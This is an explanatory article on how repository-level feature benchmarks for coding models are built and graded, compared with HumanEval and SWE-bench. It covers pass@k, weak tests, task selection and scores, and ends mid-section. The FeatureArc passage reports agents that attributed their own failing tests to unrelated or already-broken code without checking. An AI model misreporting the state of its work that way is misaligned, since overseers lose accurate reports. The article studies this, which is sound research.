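# Repository-level coding benchmarks: how feature-development tasks are built and graded, and how they differ from HumanEval

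## From single functions to whole repositories

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that are graded automatically. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the programs that generate text and code in products like ChatGPT and Claude. The early benchmarks consist of small exercises, such as writing one function that counts the vowels in a word. Newer ones start from a repository, which contains all of a software project's files and its recorded history of changes. In repository-level feature benchmarks, which are among these newer ones, the model receives a real project's code and a written description of a feature the project lacks. The model has to add the feature, and a grading program then runs tests on the result.

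Repository-level benchmarks take much of their format from single-function benchmarks such as HumanEval, including grading by tests and some of the problems that come with it.

### HumanEval

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced HumanEval to measure Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on Python code from GitHub, a site that hosts public repositories. HumanEval is a function-level benchmark: each of its 164 tasks calls for one self-contained function. The model sees the function's signature (its name and inputs) and its docstring, a short description in plain English that usually includes examples. Problem 58, in the copy of the dataset that OpenAI publishes, has the signature `def common(l1: list, l2: list)`, which names the function and its two input lists. The docstring asks for the "sorted unique common elements" of the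 two lists and gives two worked examples. That is all the model sees. It writes the body of the function, and the grader then runs four tests on it:

| Test | The two input lists | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| First | `[1, 4, 3, 34, 653, 2, 5]` and `[5, 7, 1, 5, 9, 653, 121]` | `[1, 5, 653]` |
| Second | `[5, 3, 2, 8]` and `[3, 2]` | `[2, 3]` |
| Third | `[4, 3, 2, 8]` and `[3, 2, 4]` | `[2, 3, 4]` |
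| Fourth | `[4, 3, 2, 8]` and an empty list | an empty list |

Each test in the dataset is one line of Python. The third is `assert candidate([4, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2, 4]) == [2, 3, 4]`, where `candidate` stands for the model's function. The line calls the function and raises an error if the output differs from the value on the right. The model solves the problem if all four lines run without an error. The first two tests repeat the examples in the docstring, so only the last two check cases the model was not given. Every problem also comes with a working reference solution, which is not shown to the model. For `common`, it is six lines of code that compare the two lists element by element, collect the matches and return them in sorted order.

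Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand to avoid contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data. A model that has memorised an answer can score well without being able to program. Codex was trained on 54 million public repositories, and more than ten repositories on GitHub contained solutions to problems from a single programming-contest site.

HumanEval's use of tests for grading has outlasted its problems. Researchers had mostly graded generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution, often with BLEU, a machine-translation score that counts shared word sequences. But a correct version of `common` can share almost no text with the reference, and a wrong version can differ from it by one character. Chen and colleagues found that the BLEU scores of Codex's correct and incorrect programs overlapped too much to distinguish them reliably.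 Running the code avoids this problem for the behavior that the tests cover.

### Counting successes with pass@k

Language models generate output partly at random, so a model can fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. HumanEval scores therefore use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all the tests. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generated a larger number n of attempts per problem (n = 200), counted the c correct ones, and calculated the probability that k attempts picked at random from the n would include a correct one. This gives a less noisy estimate than generating only k attempts and checking whether any of them passes.

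The calculation is easiest through the failures. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose k attempts out of n. A group contains no correct attempt only if all its members come from the n − c wrong ones, and there are $\binom{n-c}{k}$ such groups. The rest contain at least one success, hence

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

for one problem. The benchmark score is the average of this over all problems.

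Suppose a model makes 10 attempts and 3 are correct. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, which is the share of correct attempts. For k = 5, there are 252 possible groups of five attempts, of which 21 contain only wrong attempts, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. If fewer than k attempts are wrong, every group contains at least one correct attempt, so pass@k is 1.

The group-counting formula gives an unbiased estimate of pass@k. If the model's true success rate on a problem is p, any particular group of k independent attempts is all wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the share of all-wrong groups has the same expected value. Substituting the observed success rate of 0.3 for p gives 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, or about 0.83, which is noticeably lower than the group-counting result. On average, this simpler calculation underestimates pass@k for every k above 1, because it amounts to drawing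 from the ten attempts with replacement, so the same failure can appear several times in one group.

A high pass@k for large k can be misleading, because someone still has to pick out the working attempt. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters using a version of Codex that they had trained further on standalone functions. With 100 attempts per problem, the model solved 77.5% of HumanEval when they used the tests to choose among the attempts. It solved 44.5% when they chose the attempt to which the model assigned the highest average probability, and 37.7% with only one attempt per problem.

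### What the scores were, and what they are now

In 2021 the largest standard Codex model solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems on the first attempt, and GPT-3, a general text model of the same family, solved none. Chen and colleagues wrote that a strong student who had just finished an introductory programming course should do better than Codex. They also tested artificial problems that chained together simple text operations, such as "convert to lowercase" and then "remove every third character". Each additional step cut the success rate by a factor of two to three, an early sign that these models would struggle with larger tasks.

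Two years later GPT-4 scored 88.4% on HumanEval, but some of the solutions counted as correct were wrong. To find out how many, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built EvalPlus. It prompts ChatGPT with the reference solution to generate about 30 difficult inputs for each problem. It then alters these mechanically, for example by adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce about a thousand more. EvalPlus runs the model's program and the reference solution on the same inputs and compares the outputs. The expanded benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per problem, roughly 80 times as many as HumanEval.

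In the problem `common`, for example, the original tests missed a bug. ChatGPT's solution found the shared elements and sorted them correctly, but its last line converted the sorted list to a set, which does not preserve order in Python. The standard Python interpreter often returns small sets of small integers in ascending order anyway because of how it stores them, so the solution passed all four original tests. EvalPlus added a test with the lists [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1], which the solution fails because the 8 comes out first.

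These tests check too little, so wrong or incomplete solutions pass. With the extra tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models that had been level with or behind ChatGPT, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, moved ahead of it.

Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of the 164 reference solutions. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One function for checking dates rejected 31 December 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets. A correct program fails any test that relies on a wrong reference solution. Correct work can also fail when a docstring is vague and the test accepts only one of its possible readings. Such a test is overly strict, meaning that it demands details the requirement never stated. Both faults also occur in repository benchmarks, where they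 are harder to spot because the programs are much larger.

HumanEval can no longer distinguish between leading models. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic on HumanEval+, with five attempts per problem. Claude Opus 5 scored 95.2%, GPT-6 Astra 94.8%, and o3-pro, in last place, 90.7%. The 4.5-point spread corresponds to about seven problems and is narrower than the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 5 alone (92.0% to 98.2%). On a set of multi-step office tasks, the same eight models scored between 19% and 67%. The HumanEval problems have been public since 2021, and Li and colleagues could not rule out that contamination may have raised some of the coding scores.

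### SWE-bench and the move to repositories

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) replaced the invented exercises with work that programmers had already done. Its 2,294 tasks come from twelve popular Python projects on GitHub. Each task is based on an issue, where somebody reports a bug or requests a feature, and a pull request that resolved it. A pull request contains a proposed patch, meaning the lines to add to and remove from the repository, and the discussion of it. The project's maintainers review the pull request before they merge it.

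The task starts from the project as it was just before that pull request. The model receives this base version and the text of the issue, and it returns a patch. The grader applies the patch and runs the project's tests, including those the original developer wrote for the change. The developer's tests are called hidden tests because the model cannot see them while it works. The developer's patch is the reference solution, which many papers call the gold patch. The model's patch need not resemble it, as long as the tests pass.

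OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives a short example from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. The issue reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the input `"(2*x)/(x-1)"` because it uses a variable before giving it a value. The new test is one line long and checks that `kernS` turns this text into the corresponding formula. This specification is no more demanding than the one for `common`, but the model has to find `kernS` in a large library, work out which path through the code leaves the variable without a value, and fix that path without breaking the others.

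SWE-bench grades with two groups of tests, and nearly all later repository benchmarks have kept them. Take an invented project that saves reports as JSON files, a common data format, and suppose the requirement is to offer spreadsheet-style CSV files as well. Three tests are relevant:

| Test | Before the change | With the reference solution | With patch A | With patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON is still the default format | passes | passes | passes | fails |
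| A CSV file starts with the column names | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| A CSV file copes with commas inside a cell | fails | passes | fails | passes |

The two CSV tests are fail-to-pass tests, which fail before the feature exists and must pass afterwards. The JSON test is a pass-to-pass test, which passes before the change and must still pass after it. Patch A implements only part of the feature. Patch B implements all of it but makes CSV the default, so every user who relied on the JSON default gets the wrong file.

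Neither patch resolves the task, because a patch must pass every required test to do so. The share of tasks that a model resolves is its resolved rate. Some benchmarks also give partial credit through a passed rate, which is the share of a task's fail-to-pass tests that pass, averaged across tasks. Patch A would score 50% on this measure, while Patch B would score 100% despite breaking existing behavior, because the passed rate leaves out the pass-to-pass tests.

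In the first SWE-bench experiments the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. It had to write its patch in one step, using only the files a search program had selected. In later systems the model works as an agent, reading files, editing code and running commands over many steps. Software called a scaffold, such as OpenHands or Claude Code, gives the model tools and manages its context, the text it has in view at any moment. In 2024 OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers had reviewed and approved, though faults remained. By late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 was resolving 74.4% of that subset.

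Most SWE-bench tasks are repairs. *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of feature requests at 18 to 22%. Most tasks are also short. Developers who reviewed a sample of the original tasks for OpenAI estimated that 77.8% of them would take an experienced engineer less than an hour.

### How large a feature task is

FeatureBench has 200 tasks, each created by removing a working feature from one of 24 Python projects. The agent has to put the feature back. Instead of an issue, it receives a requirement document, which some papers call a problem statement or PRD. This document describes the missing feature's behaviour and specifies its interface: the names, import paths, inputs and outputs that other code, including the tests, uses to call it. There are two difficulty levels. On the first, the agent works inside the remaining project, while on the second it builds the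 same functionality from scratch with no surrounding code.

The table sets the first level beside the two older formats. All sizes are averages per task.

| | HumanEval | SWE-bench | FeatureBench, level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Signature and docstring | Issue text and repository | Requirement document with interface, and repository without the feature |
| Length of the text | About 450 characters (60 to 80 words) | 195 words | 4,818 words |
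| Code context | None, apart from an occasional helper function | 438,000 lines in 3,010 files, not counting tests | The rest of the project |
| Output | Body of one function | Patch | New code that the tests can call directly |
| Lines in the solution | 7.8 | 32.8 | 790.2 |
| Files in the solution | 1 | 1.7 | 15.7 |
| Functions in the solution | 1 | 3 | 29.2 |
| Grading | 7.7 tests | 120.8 tests, 9.1 of them fail-to-pass | 302 tests, 62.7 of them fail-to-pass |

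Chen and colleagues did not publish HumanEval's sizes in this form, so the sizes in the HumanEval column come from other sources. The figure of 7.8 lines is from *CoderEval* (2023), another coding benchmark. The text length is based on the average HumanEval prompt length listed by EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, which is 610 characters. About 160 of those characters are a fixed instruction that the toolkit adds before every problem. The conversion to words is an estimate, since code does not divide neatly into words.

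The line counts are not strictly comparable either. SWE-bench counts lines added or removed, and a few very large patches raise its average. The largest, at 5,888 lines, adds about 2.6 lines to the mean by itself. Zhou and colleagues kept only FeatureBench tasks with more than 100 lines to write and at least ten fail-to-pass checks, so the FeatureBench average is a poor guide to the size of a typical feature. *SWE-Dev* (Du, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower average for its feature tasks, 190 lines across three files, which is still almost six times the size of the average SWE-bench patch.

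With these reservations, a FeatureBench solution is about 100 times as long as a HumanEval function and 24 times as long as a SWE-bench patch. The task descriptions grow almost in proportion, with about six words per line of solution in both SWE-bench and FeatureBench and eight to ten in HumanEval. By this crude measure, the larger tasks are not obviously vaguer than the small ones, but the agent must read and write more, and keep more code consistent.

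Scores fell sharply for the models of late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 74.4% on SWE-bench Verified, resolved 11.0% of FeatureBench tasks when run in Claude Code. GPT-5.1-Codex had the best result in that first evaluation, at 12.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 resolved only 5.2% of the FeatureBench tasks from repositories that also appear in SWE-bench, so the use of different repositories does not explain the gap.

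Part of the drop, though, comes from the number of tests an agent must pass to resolve a task. Claude Opus 4.5 had a passed rate of 43.3%, far above its resolved rate. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of passing each of 63 fail-to-pass tests, it would pass all of them only 4% of the time. Real test results are not independent, since one missing import can make every test in a file fail. The actual effect is therefore smaller, but the resolved rate is still a stricter measure with 63 tests than with nine.

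### What a feature task adds

An agent working in a large project first has to find where to make its changes. In the early SWE-bench runs, a keyword search chose the files that the model saw, and in almost half of the tasks it returned none of the files that the developer had edited. When Jimenez and colleagues supplied exactly those files, Claude 2's resolved rate rose from 1.96% to 4.8%. Cutting the files down to the code around the edits raised it to 5.9%. Finding the right code was clearly part of the difficulty, but the model still failed on about 94% of tasks when it was shown where to work. FeatureBench makes the search somewhat easier because its requirement documents state the import path of the new feature, but the agent must still discover which existing parts the feature depends on.

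New code also has to fit the code around it. A HumanEval function calls little besides Python's built-in operations, which models can use without looking them up. A feature calls functions and objects that exist only in its project, so the agent has to open the files that define them to learn their inputs and attributes. Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped that step on FeatureBench. Zhou and colleagues found many failures in which the agent had guessed how a component in another file worked, and the program crashed because an input had the wrong type or an attribute did not exist.

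The most common crash occurred when the running code referred to an undefined name. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to features that span several files, where the agent edits one file and loses track of the references between it and the others. Keeping about thirty functions consistent with each other is a design problem even when the requirement document specifies the outer interface.

Du and colleagues' results help separate this difficulty from that of finding the right place in the code. They sorted their tasks by how many layers of functions call one another, and in the tests without agents they gave each model the relevant code. The best models solved roughly half of the tasks with one or two layers and only about a fifth of those with three or more. Agents that could run and repair their code solved 56% of the deeper tasks, which suggests that a good part of the difficulty is getting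 all the pieces right on the first try.

Finally, the change must not break what already works. Nothing else depends on a HumanEval function, but a change to a repository can affect other features and users, so repository-level benchmarks include pass-to-pass tests that check existing behaviour. SWE-bench runs a median of 51 of these tests per task, and the first level of FeatureBench runs about 240 on average. A patch can still count as resolved if it breaks something the tests don't cover. FeatureBench, for example, draws its pass-to-pass tests from five randomly chosen test files per task.

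## Making a task from a merged pull request

SWE-bench showed that a merged pull request supplies most of what a benchmark task needs. Later benchmarks use SWE-bench's largely automatic procedure but choose pull requests by different rules, which determine what kind of feature work a score reflects.

### One feature, step by step

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) takes its example task from a change to Open Library, an Internet Archive project that aims to create a web page for every published book. Open Library's BookWorm component fetches missing details, such as the title or publisher, from Amazon and the book database ISBNdb. When neither had good data, Open Library could end up with a placeholder entry like "Book 978...", so its developers added Google Books as a fallback. The benchmark covers bug fixes as well as features and has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public.

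Deng and colleagues first chose actively maintained projects from several fields and capped each at 100 tasks, so that a model could not score well by being good at a single codebase. They then searched each project's history for pairs of consecutive commits (saved versions of the code) in which the newer version resolves an issue. The agent starts from the older commit. They dropped trivial changes of up to ten lines, and the remaining reference solutions average 107 lines across four files.

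Benchmark builders then divide the pull request's changes into two patches. Changes to test files form the test patch, which supplies the hidden tests, and everything else forms the code patch, which becomes the reference solution. In the Open Library task, the code patch includes `fetch_google_book`, which requests a record from Google, and `process_google_book`, which converts that record to Open Library's format. The problem statement requires tests of the conversion with complete and incomplete records, and a check that the program returns nothing when Google finds no match or more than one.

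Old code often runs only with the library versions of its time, so someone has to rebuild that environment. Deng and colleagues had professional engineers do this in Docker containers, which package a program with its libraries so that it runs the same way on any machine.

The benchmark's builders can then sort the tests into fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass by running them first on the old code and then with the reference solution added. Deng and colleagues repeated the run with the reference solution several times and discarded tasks whose results varied. Human reviewers then removed fail-to-pass tests that were too broad or unrelated to the task description, and dropped the task if no suitable test remained.

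Features complicate the first run. A test file that imports `process_google_book` crashes on the old code because the function does not exist yet. SWE-bench's procedure discards tasks with such errors, but benchmarks for features have to keep them. These errors occur in 276 of the 634 tasks in *Doc2Feat-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), so the SWE-bench rule would have removed 44% of that collection. This probably helps explain why SWE-bench contains so few feature tasks.

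The last piece is the text for the agent, which in the Open Library task has three parts. The problem statement follows the project's own issue template and explains why the feature is useful. Eight requirements add details that the tests may depend on. For example, the problem statement proposes querying Google whenever an Amazon lookup fails or only an ISBN-13 (the 13-digit book number) is available. One requirement limits this to ISBN-13 lookups where Amazon returned nothing and the request sets both `high_priority=true` and `stage_import=true`. The third part, the interface, lists four functions, two classes and their methods, with file paths. Without the interface, an agent that wrote a working function but named it `convert_google_record` would fail the tests.

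### What the selection rules exclude

A pull request can fix a bug, tidy the code, add a feature or do all three, and its title does not always show which. *FEA-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds features by using a program to compare the Python files before and after each pull request. The pull request must add at least one function or class, and the new functions and classes must account for more than 25% of the edited lines. *FEA-Bench* then keeps only the pull requests that GPT-4o classifies as new features based on their descriptions.

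The threshold is low because a new component usually requires changes to the code around it. The average FEA-Bench solution edits 128.5 lines. New functions and classes account for 87.1 of these, and the other 41.4 connect them to the project. The agent receives the signatures of the new components, so it does not have to guess their names.

FeatBench, a 2025 benchmark with 156 tasks, has nearly the opposite rule to FEA-Bench. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) describes FeatBench as accepting only pull requests that change existing functions without adding or deleting any. A new option for an existing export function would qualify, but a new exporter would not. Almost no pull request could qualify for both benchmarks, although both call their tasks feature implementation. For FeatBench, a language model rewrites the pull request's text to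 leave out hints about the implementation. Omitting these hints matters less than it would in FEA-Bench because the functions that the tests call already have names, though a new option may still need one.

Doc2Feat-Bench, first released in 2025 as NoCode-bench, uses developers' own labels to identify pull requests that add features. Jiang and colleagues began with the 12 projects in SWE-bench and kept the ten whose release notes mark entries as features and link them to pull requests. They excluded Flask and SymPy because their notes lack such labels. Each pull request must change the code, the tests and the documentation. The agent receives the documentation change, written for the project's users, as its requirement document.

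User documentation rarely mentions every name a test needs. Jiang and colleagues therefore list the names that the pull request introduces in both the code and the test files, then remove those already in the documentation. The remaining names become "identifier hints", which one version of the benchmark includes and the other omits.

The fourth collection, *RACE-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also uses the 12 SWE-bench projects. It includes only pull requests that change test files and link to an issue, which provides the feature request. DeepSeek sorted the pull requests by purpose, and the researchers rechecked those it labelled as features. RACE-Bench gives the agent the fail-to-pass tests along with the issue, so the agent can read the required names from the tests. Its scores therefore reflect a different task from those of benchmarks that hide the tests.

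| Benchmark | What a change must contain | What the rule leaves out | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEA-Bench | A new function or class, with new components making up over 25% of the edited lines | Features built by altering existing functions | 1,401 |
| FeatBench | Edits to existing functions, with none added or deleted | Features that need new functions | 156 |
| Doc2Feat-Bench | A feature label in the release notes, and edits to code, tests and documentation | Undocumented features and projects without labelled notes | 634 |
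| RACE-Bench | Edits to tests, a linked issue and a new-feature label | Features that nobody requested in an issue | 528 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | More than a trivial edit, with tests | Very small changes | 1,865 |

All five also leave out features that were merged without tests. This appears to exclude a large part of the work. FEA-Bench reports that fewer than half of the 12,857 merged pull requests in SymPy, an algebra library, changed a test file. Many of the rest were probably documentation or maintenance, but some were presumably features left out only because they had no tests.

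### How many candidates survive

Three of the benchmarks have published counts for their filters. The figures for FEA-Bench below cover SymPy alone, its largest source of tasks.

| Stage | RACE-Bench | Doc2Feat-Bench | FEA-Bench (SymPy only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First count | 14,333 merged pull requests with test changes and a linked issue | 3,263 pull requests that release notes label as features | 12,857 merged pull requests, 6,034 of them with test files |
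| After the rules for features and content | 2,931 | 1,571 | 819 |
| After running the tests | 580 | 634 | 239 |
| Final tasks | 528 | 634 | 239 |

Running the tests removed more than half of the remaining candidates for all three benchmarks, although their starting points differ too much to compare overall survival rates. RACE-Bench kept 20% at this step, FEA-Bench 29% of the SymPy candidates and Doc2Feat-Bench 40%. One likely reason for the difference is how much repair each team attempted. Liu and colleagues discarded a RACE-Bench candidate if any part of the setup failed. Jiang and colleagues inspected failed installations by hand, and one fix, such as pinning a library to an older version, often made many tasks from the same project usable.

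Each RACE-Bench task includes a description of the reasoning behind its reference solution, and a language model helped write these descriptions. A second model audited them, and Liu and colleagues removed the tasks for which it found errors. This final filter, which did not involve the tests, reduced the benchmark from 580 tasks to 528.

The difficulty of installing projects affects which features end up in a benchmark. Li and colleagues wanted FEA-Bench to cover many projects, so they began with a list of 8,000 widely used Python packages. About 600 had a licence and more than 1,000 pull requests. They tried installing each of these with one standard command, ran the tests of up to 20 pull requests, and kept the project if at least one set of tests passed. That left 101 projects, to which they added 18 with existing SWE-bench setups.

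Only 83 of the 119 projects yielded any tasks, and yields varied widely. Faker, a library that generates fake names and addresses for testing software, yielded 126 tasks from 186 candidates, while Pyro, a library for probabilistic modelling, yielded three from 369. Pyro's yield was probably low because the standard installation lacked something its tests needed, rather than because nearly all its features were unusable.

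As a result, five projects account for 684 of the 1,401 tasks, or 49%, so the tasks may be much less varied than readers would expect from a benchmark drawn from 83 repositories. This concentration can also affect the score, because the models whose results Li and colleagues broke down by project type solved the largest share of tasks in Faker.

### Text written for colleagues

The code in these tasks is real, and in most cases a maintainer reviewed it before merging it. This is a considerable advantage over invented exercises because someone wanted the feature and at least one solution fits the project. The accompanying text is less reliable because it was written for people who knew the code and could ask questions.

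The only description of one change in SWE-Bench Pro was the commit message "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)". vCard is a file format for address books. A developer on the project would know which importer this meant and how it handled older versions of the format. For the benchmark, a human writer expanded the message into a full issue. The writer explained that version 4.0 files produce an error or an empty contact, gave steps to reproduce the problem, and said the importer should ignore unknown fields without aborting.

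To measure how often the original text is inadequate, Jiang and colleagues had two experienced Python programmers rate each of 238 tasks from Doc2Feat-Bench for the clarity of its documentation and the accuracy of its tests. Only 114 tasks, or 48%, passed. The raters flagged 77 for unclear documentation and 73 for poor tests, including 44 flagged for both, and excluded 18 more for other serious problems. The true share of unusable tasks may be somewhat lower, because the raters agreed only moderately and the study used the stricter rating whenever they differed.

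Of the 77 unclear tasks, 43% had only a brief changelog entry as documentation. In one entry, the listed change was that Birch, a method for grouping data in the library scikit-learn, now accepted `n_clusters=None`. The agent also had to know that this setting should skip the final grouping step and build the groups from an internal data structure. Another 20% of the tasks did not involve a new feature. In one, the documented change was a faster statistical method, which gave the agent no new behaviour to implement. In a further 16%, the documentation covered only a small part of the pull request's changes. For example, one note described a new check for `while` loops, but the developers had also rewritten loops across the codebase.

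There are two broad remedies for poor descriptions, and each changes what the benchmark measures. One is to discard the worst descriptions. Li and colleagues did this for a smaller edition of FEA-Bench with 200 tasks, which excludes descriptions that contain images or fewer than 40 words, among other things. This keeps the developers' own words but favours well-documented features. The same edition also leaves out large changes to limit the difficulty.

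The other remedy is to write the missing text, as SWE-Bench Pro does. Without the added requirements and interface, GPT-5's resolved rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. The people who wrote these additions consulted the reference solution and the tests, whereas the original developer had to settle many of those details alone. With the full text, the benchmark therefore measures whether a model can carry out a detailed specification. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the harder version, with only the problem statement, is also interesting, although its tests reject some valid solutions.

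### Features that took several pull requests

Developers often build a feature in pieces. A first pull request may add a basic version, and later ones extend it as users ask for more. A task based on one pull request captures only one of these steps, so Zhou and colleagues designed FeatureBench around features that span several. Li and colleagues note that many projects added their main functions before they had a strict review process or even used GitHub, so this work left no usable pull requests. Tasks made from pull requests therefore mostly cover additions to mature software.

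Each task in *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reconstructs successive stages of one feature, and the agent must build each stage on its own earlier code. In one example, the first stage adds a command that starts a run and returns its identifier. The second adds a command that starts a run and waits for it to finish, and the third lets users supply files. If the first command is faulty, the second will probably be faulty too.

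Language-model agents find such sequences by linking commits that share code, file history, references or imports. A reviewing model keeps a sequence only if every stage extends the same visible feature. The pipeline then removes all the selected changes from the latest version of the project to create the starting code, and restores them one stage at a time. It runs the developers' tests before and after each stage to sort them into fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass. Another model uses the patch and the tests to write a requirement document and an interface for each stage.

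Wang and colleagues sampled 100 of these tasks, split equally among Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go, and removed those with defects or weak links between stages. The remaining 73 tasks have 263 stages in total, with two to ten per task. The reference solution changes a median of 426 lines of source code per stage.

The agent works in one continuous session and sees the requirements for one stage at a time. Hidden tests run after every stage, but the agent does not learn the results, and nobody repairs its code before the next stage. At the end, a separate set of tests checks the whole feature.

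Across ten agents, 62.7% of runs passed the first stage and 28.5% produced a working feature at the end. Claude Opus 5.5 did best on both measures, with 83.6% and 49.3%. On tasks with five or more stages, only 1.5% of runs succeeded. A quarter of the runs that passed the last stage failed the test of the whole feature.

Much of the drop from 62.7% to 28.5% is expected when agents must pass every stage instead of only the first. Agents that had passed every earlier stage passed the next one 70.1% of the time. The average feature has 3.6 stages, so an agent must pass the first at a rate of 62.7% and another 2.6 at 70.1% each, which gives 0.627 × 0.701²·⁶, or about 25%. Later stages were therefore not much harder for an agent whose code was still correct.

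Agents rarely recovered from a failed stage. Of the 525 runs that had one, 14 ended with a working feature. Agents passed the next stage's fail-to-pass tests 70.2% of the time after passing a stage and 22.6% of the time after failing one. Some of this gap could arise because hard tasks produce failures at every stage, so Wang and colleagues also compared agents on the same stage of the same task. The rates were then 72.6% and 29.0%. Stronger agents are more likely to have passed the previous stage, but the overall gap appeared for each of the ten agents separately. Inherited errors are the most likely explanation for most of the gap.

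The agents seldom noticed these errors. Three language models read the records of each run and judged that, in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent had overlooked it. A human reviewer agreed with their labels in 56 of 60 sampled cases. When agents did notice an error, they fixed it in 34 of 50 cases.

The agents' own tests only weakly predicted whether their code would pass the hidden tests. Stages that ended with a passing self-test passed the hidden fail-to-pass tests 52.7% of the time, compared with 45.2% for stages that ended with a failing one. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test, the agent attributed the failure to something unrelated or already broken. It had checked this on the stage's starting code in only 23 of those cases.

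Unfair hidden tests could produce the same pattern, since an agent cannot test for a requirement it was never given. Wang and colleagues checked 60 stages in which the agent's own tests passed but the hidden tests failed. The requirement documents explicitly stated the first failed expectation in 34 stages and implied it in 12. In the other 14, it followed from the existing code. The agent therefore had the necessary information in every case, though the sample is small.

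## Making a task by removing a working feature

FeatureArc used pull requests to identify the code to remove from a finished project. A project's tests can serve the same purpose. Benchmark builders choose a test file that passes, find the code it runs and delete some or all of that code. The tests now fail, so they become the fail-to-pass tests, and the deleted code becomes the reference solution. The agent's task is to restore the behaviour. Since this method does not depend on the project's history, it can cover features that have no usable pull request.

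The difficulty is choosing how much code to delete, because a feature's code calls other code, some of which other features may also need. If the builders delete too little, the agent has almost nothing to write, but if they delete too much, they break parts of the project that are unrelated to the task.

### SWE-Dev's call trees

Du and colleagues began SWE-Dev with 8,000 popular packages from PyPI, the main public index of Python software. They kept a project only if it had a recognisable test suite and its test files ran and passed in a Docker container. That left 1,072 repositories with 9,314 usable test files. FEA-Bench, which also requires a long record of pull requests, kept 101 repositories from a list of the same size.

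To find the code behind each test file, Du and colleagues then ran the file while Python's built-in trace module recorded every function it triggered in the project. They merged these records into a call tree, with the test functions at the root, the functions they call directly at depth 1, the functions those call at depth 2, and so on.

They then emptied some of the functions in the tree, using one of three fixed rules. Suppose the invented project that saves reports can already export CSV files. The test calls `export_csv`, which calls `format_row` to write each line, and `format_row` calls `format_date`. One rule empties the functions at depth 1 (`export_csv`), another empties those at depth 2 (`format_row`), and the third empties the whole chain.

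GPT-4o wrote the requirement document in two parts. It described the module's purpose from the test file and expanded the docstrings of the emptied functions with details from the code. Two engineers compared the original and expanded docstrings for 100 tasks and rated the expanded ones higher for clarity, completeness and usefulness as instructions.

This process produced 14,000 training tasks and 500 evaluation tasks. The two sets come from different repositories, so the training tasks do not include any of the projects used for evaluation. Half of the evaluation tasks are rated easy and half hard, based on the depth of the call tree.

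| Average per task | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the call tree | 1 to 2 | 3 or more |
| Lines in the solution | 109 | 172 |
| Functions in the solution | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| Test cases | 6.6 | 4.3 |

The hard tasks therefore differ in length as well as depth, since they need about 60% more code. They have fewer test cases, so the lower scores can't be explained by more tests. The evaluation tasks average about 141 lines overall. The 190-line figure Du and colleagues give for SWE-Dev mostly reflects the larger training set.

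### What the SWE-Dev scores measure

In the single-turn experiments, each model answered once and could not run code. Its prompt contained the requirement document, the code from the call tree and a list of the empty functions to fill in. The model had to return the complete files with only those functions changed. It therefore did not have to find the right place in the repository or make most of the decisions about how to divide the work.

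| Model | Setting | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Single turn | 54.37% | 19.13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Single turn | 53.09% | 19.74% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | Single turn | 49.47% | 22.51% |
| Qwen3-30B with thinking | Single turn | 23.63% | 8.30% |
| Qwen3-30B with thinking, later version | Agent | 29.68% | 6.11% |
| GPT-5 | Agent | 87.56% | 54.21% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking | Agent | 86.30% | 56.44% |

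Du and colleagues report two sets of figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the same name in different parts of their paper. Their full results show that the higher score on hard tasks, 22.51%, comes from the version that writes out its reasoning before answering. The best result without that step is 19.74%.

Du and colleagues credit the best agents' higher scores to running code and repairing it. But those agents also used newer models, and no model appears in both the agent and single-turn results. The closest match is Qwen3-30B, which they tested in two slightly different versions. As an agent, it scored six points higher than in a single turn on the easy tasks and two points lower on the hard ones. Tools may well help stronger models more, but the published results do not separate the effect of tools from the effect of better models.

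The scores probably also include partial credit. Du and colleagues report them as Pass@1, but with 250 tasks at each level, the share of tasks solved would be a multiple of 0.4%, and none of the agents' scores is. They most likely averaged the share of tests passed in each task. If so, the best agent's 56.44% is more comparable to FeatureBench's passed rate than to its resolved rate, and that agent completed fewer than 56% of the hard tasks.

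The largely automatic method produced 14,000 training tasks. Du and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the reference solutions, and its score on the hard tasks rose from 6.68% to 18.89%, close to GPT-4o's score.

### How FeatureBench decides what to cut

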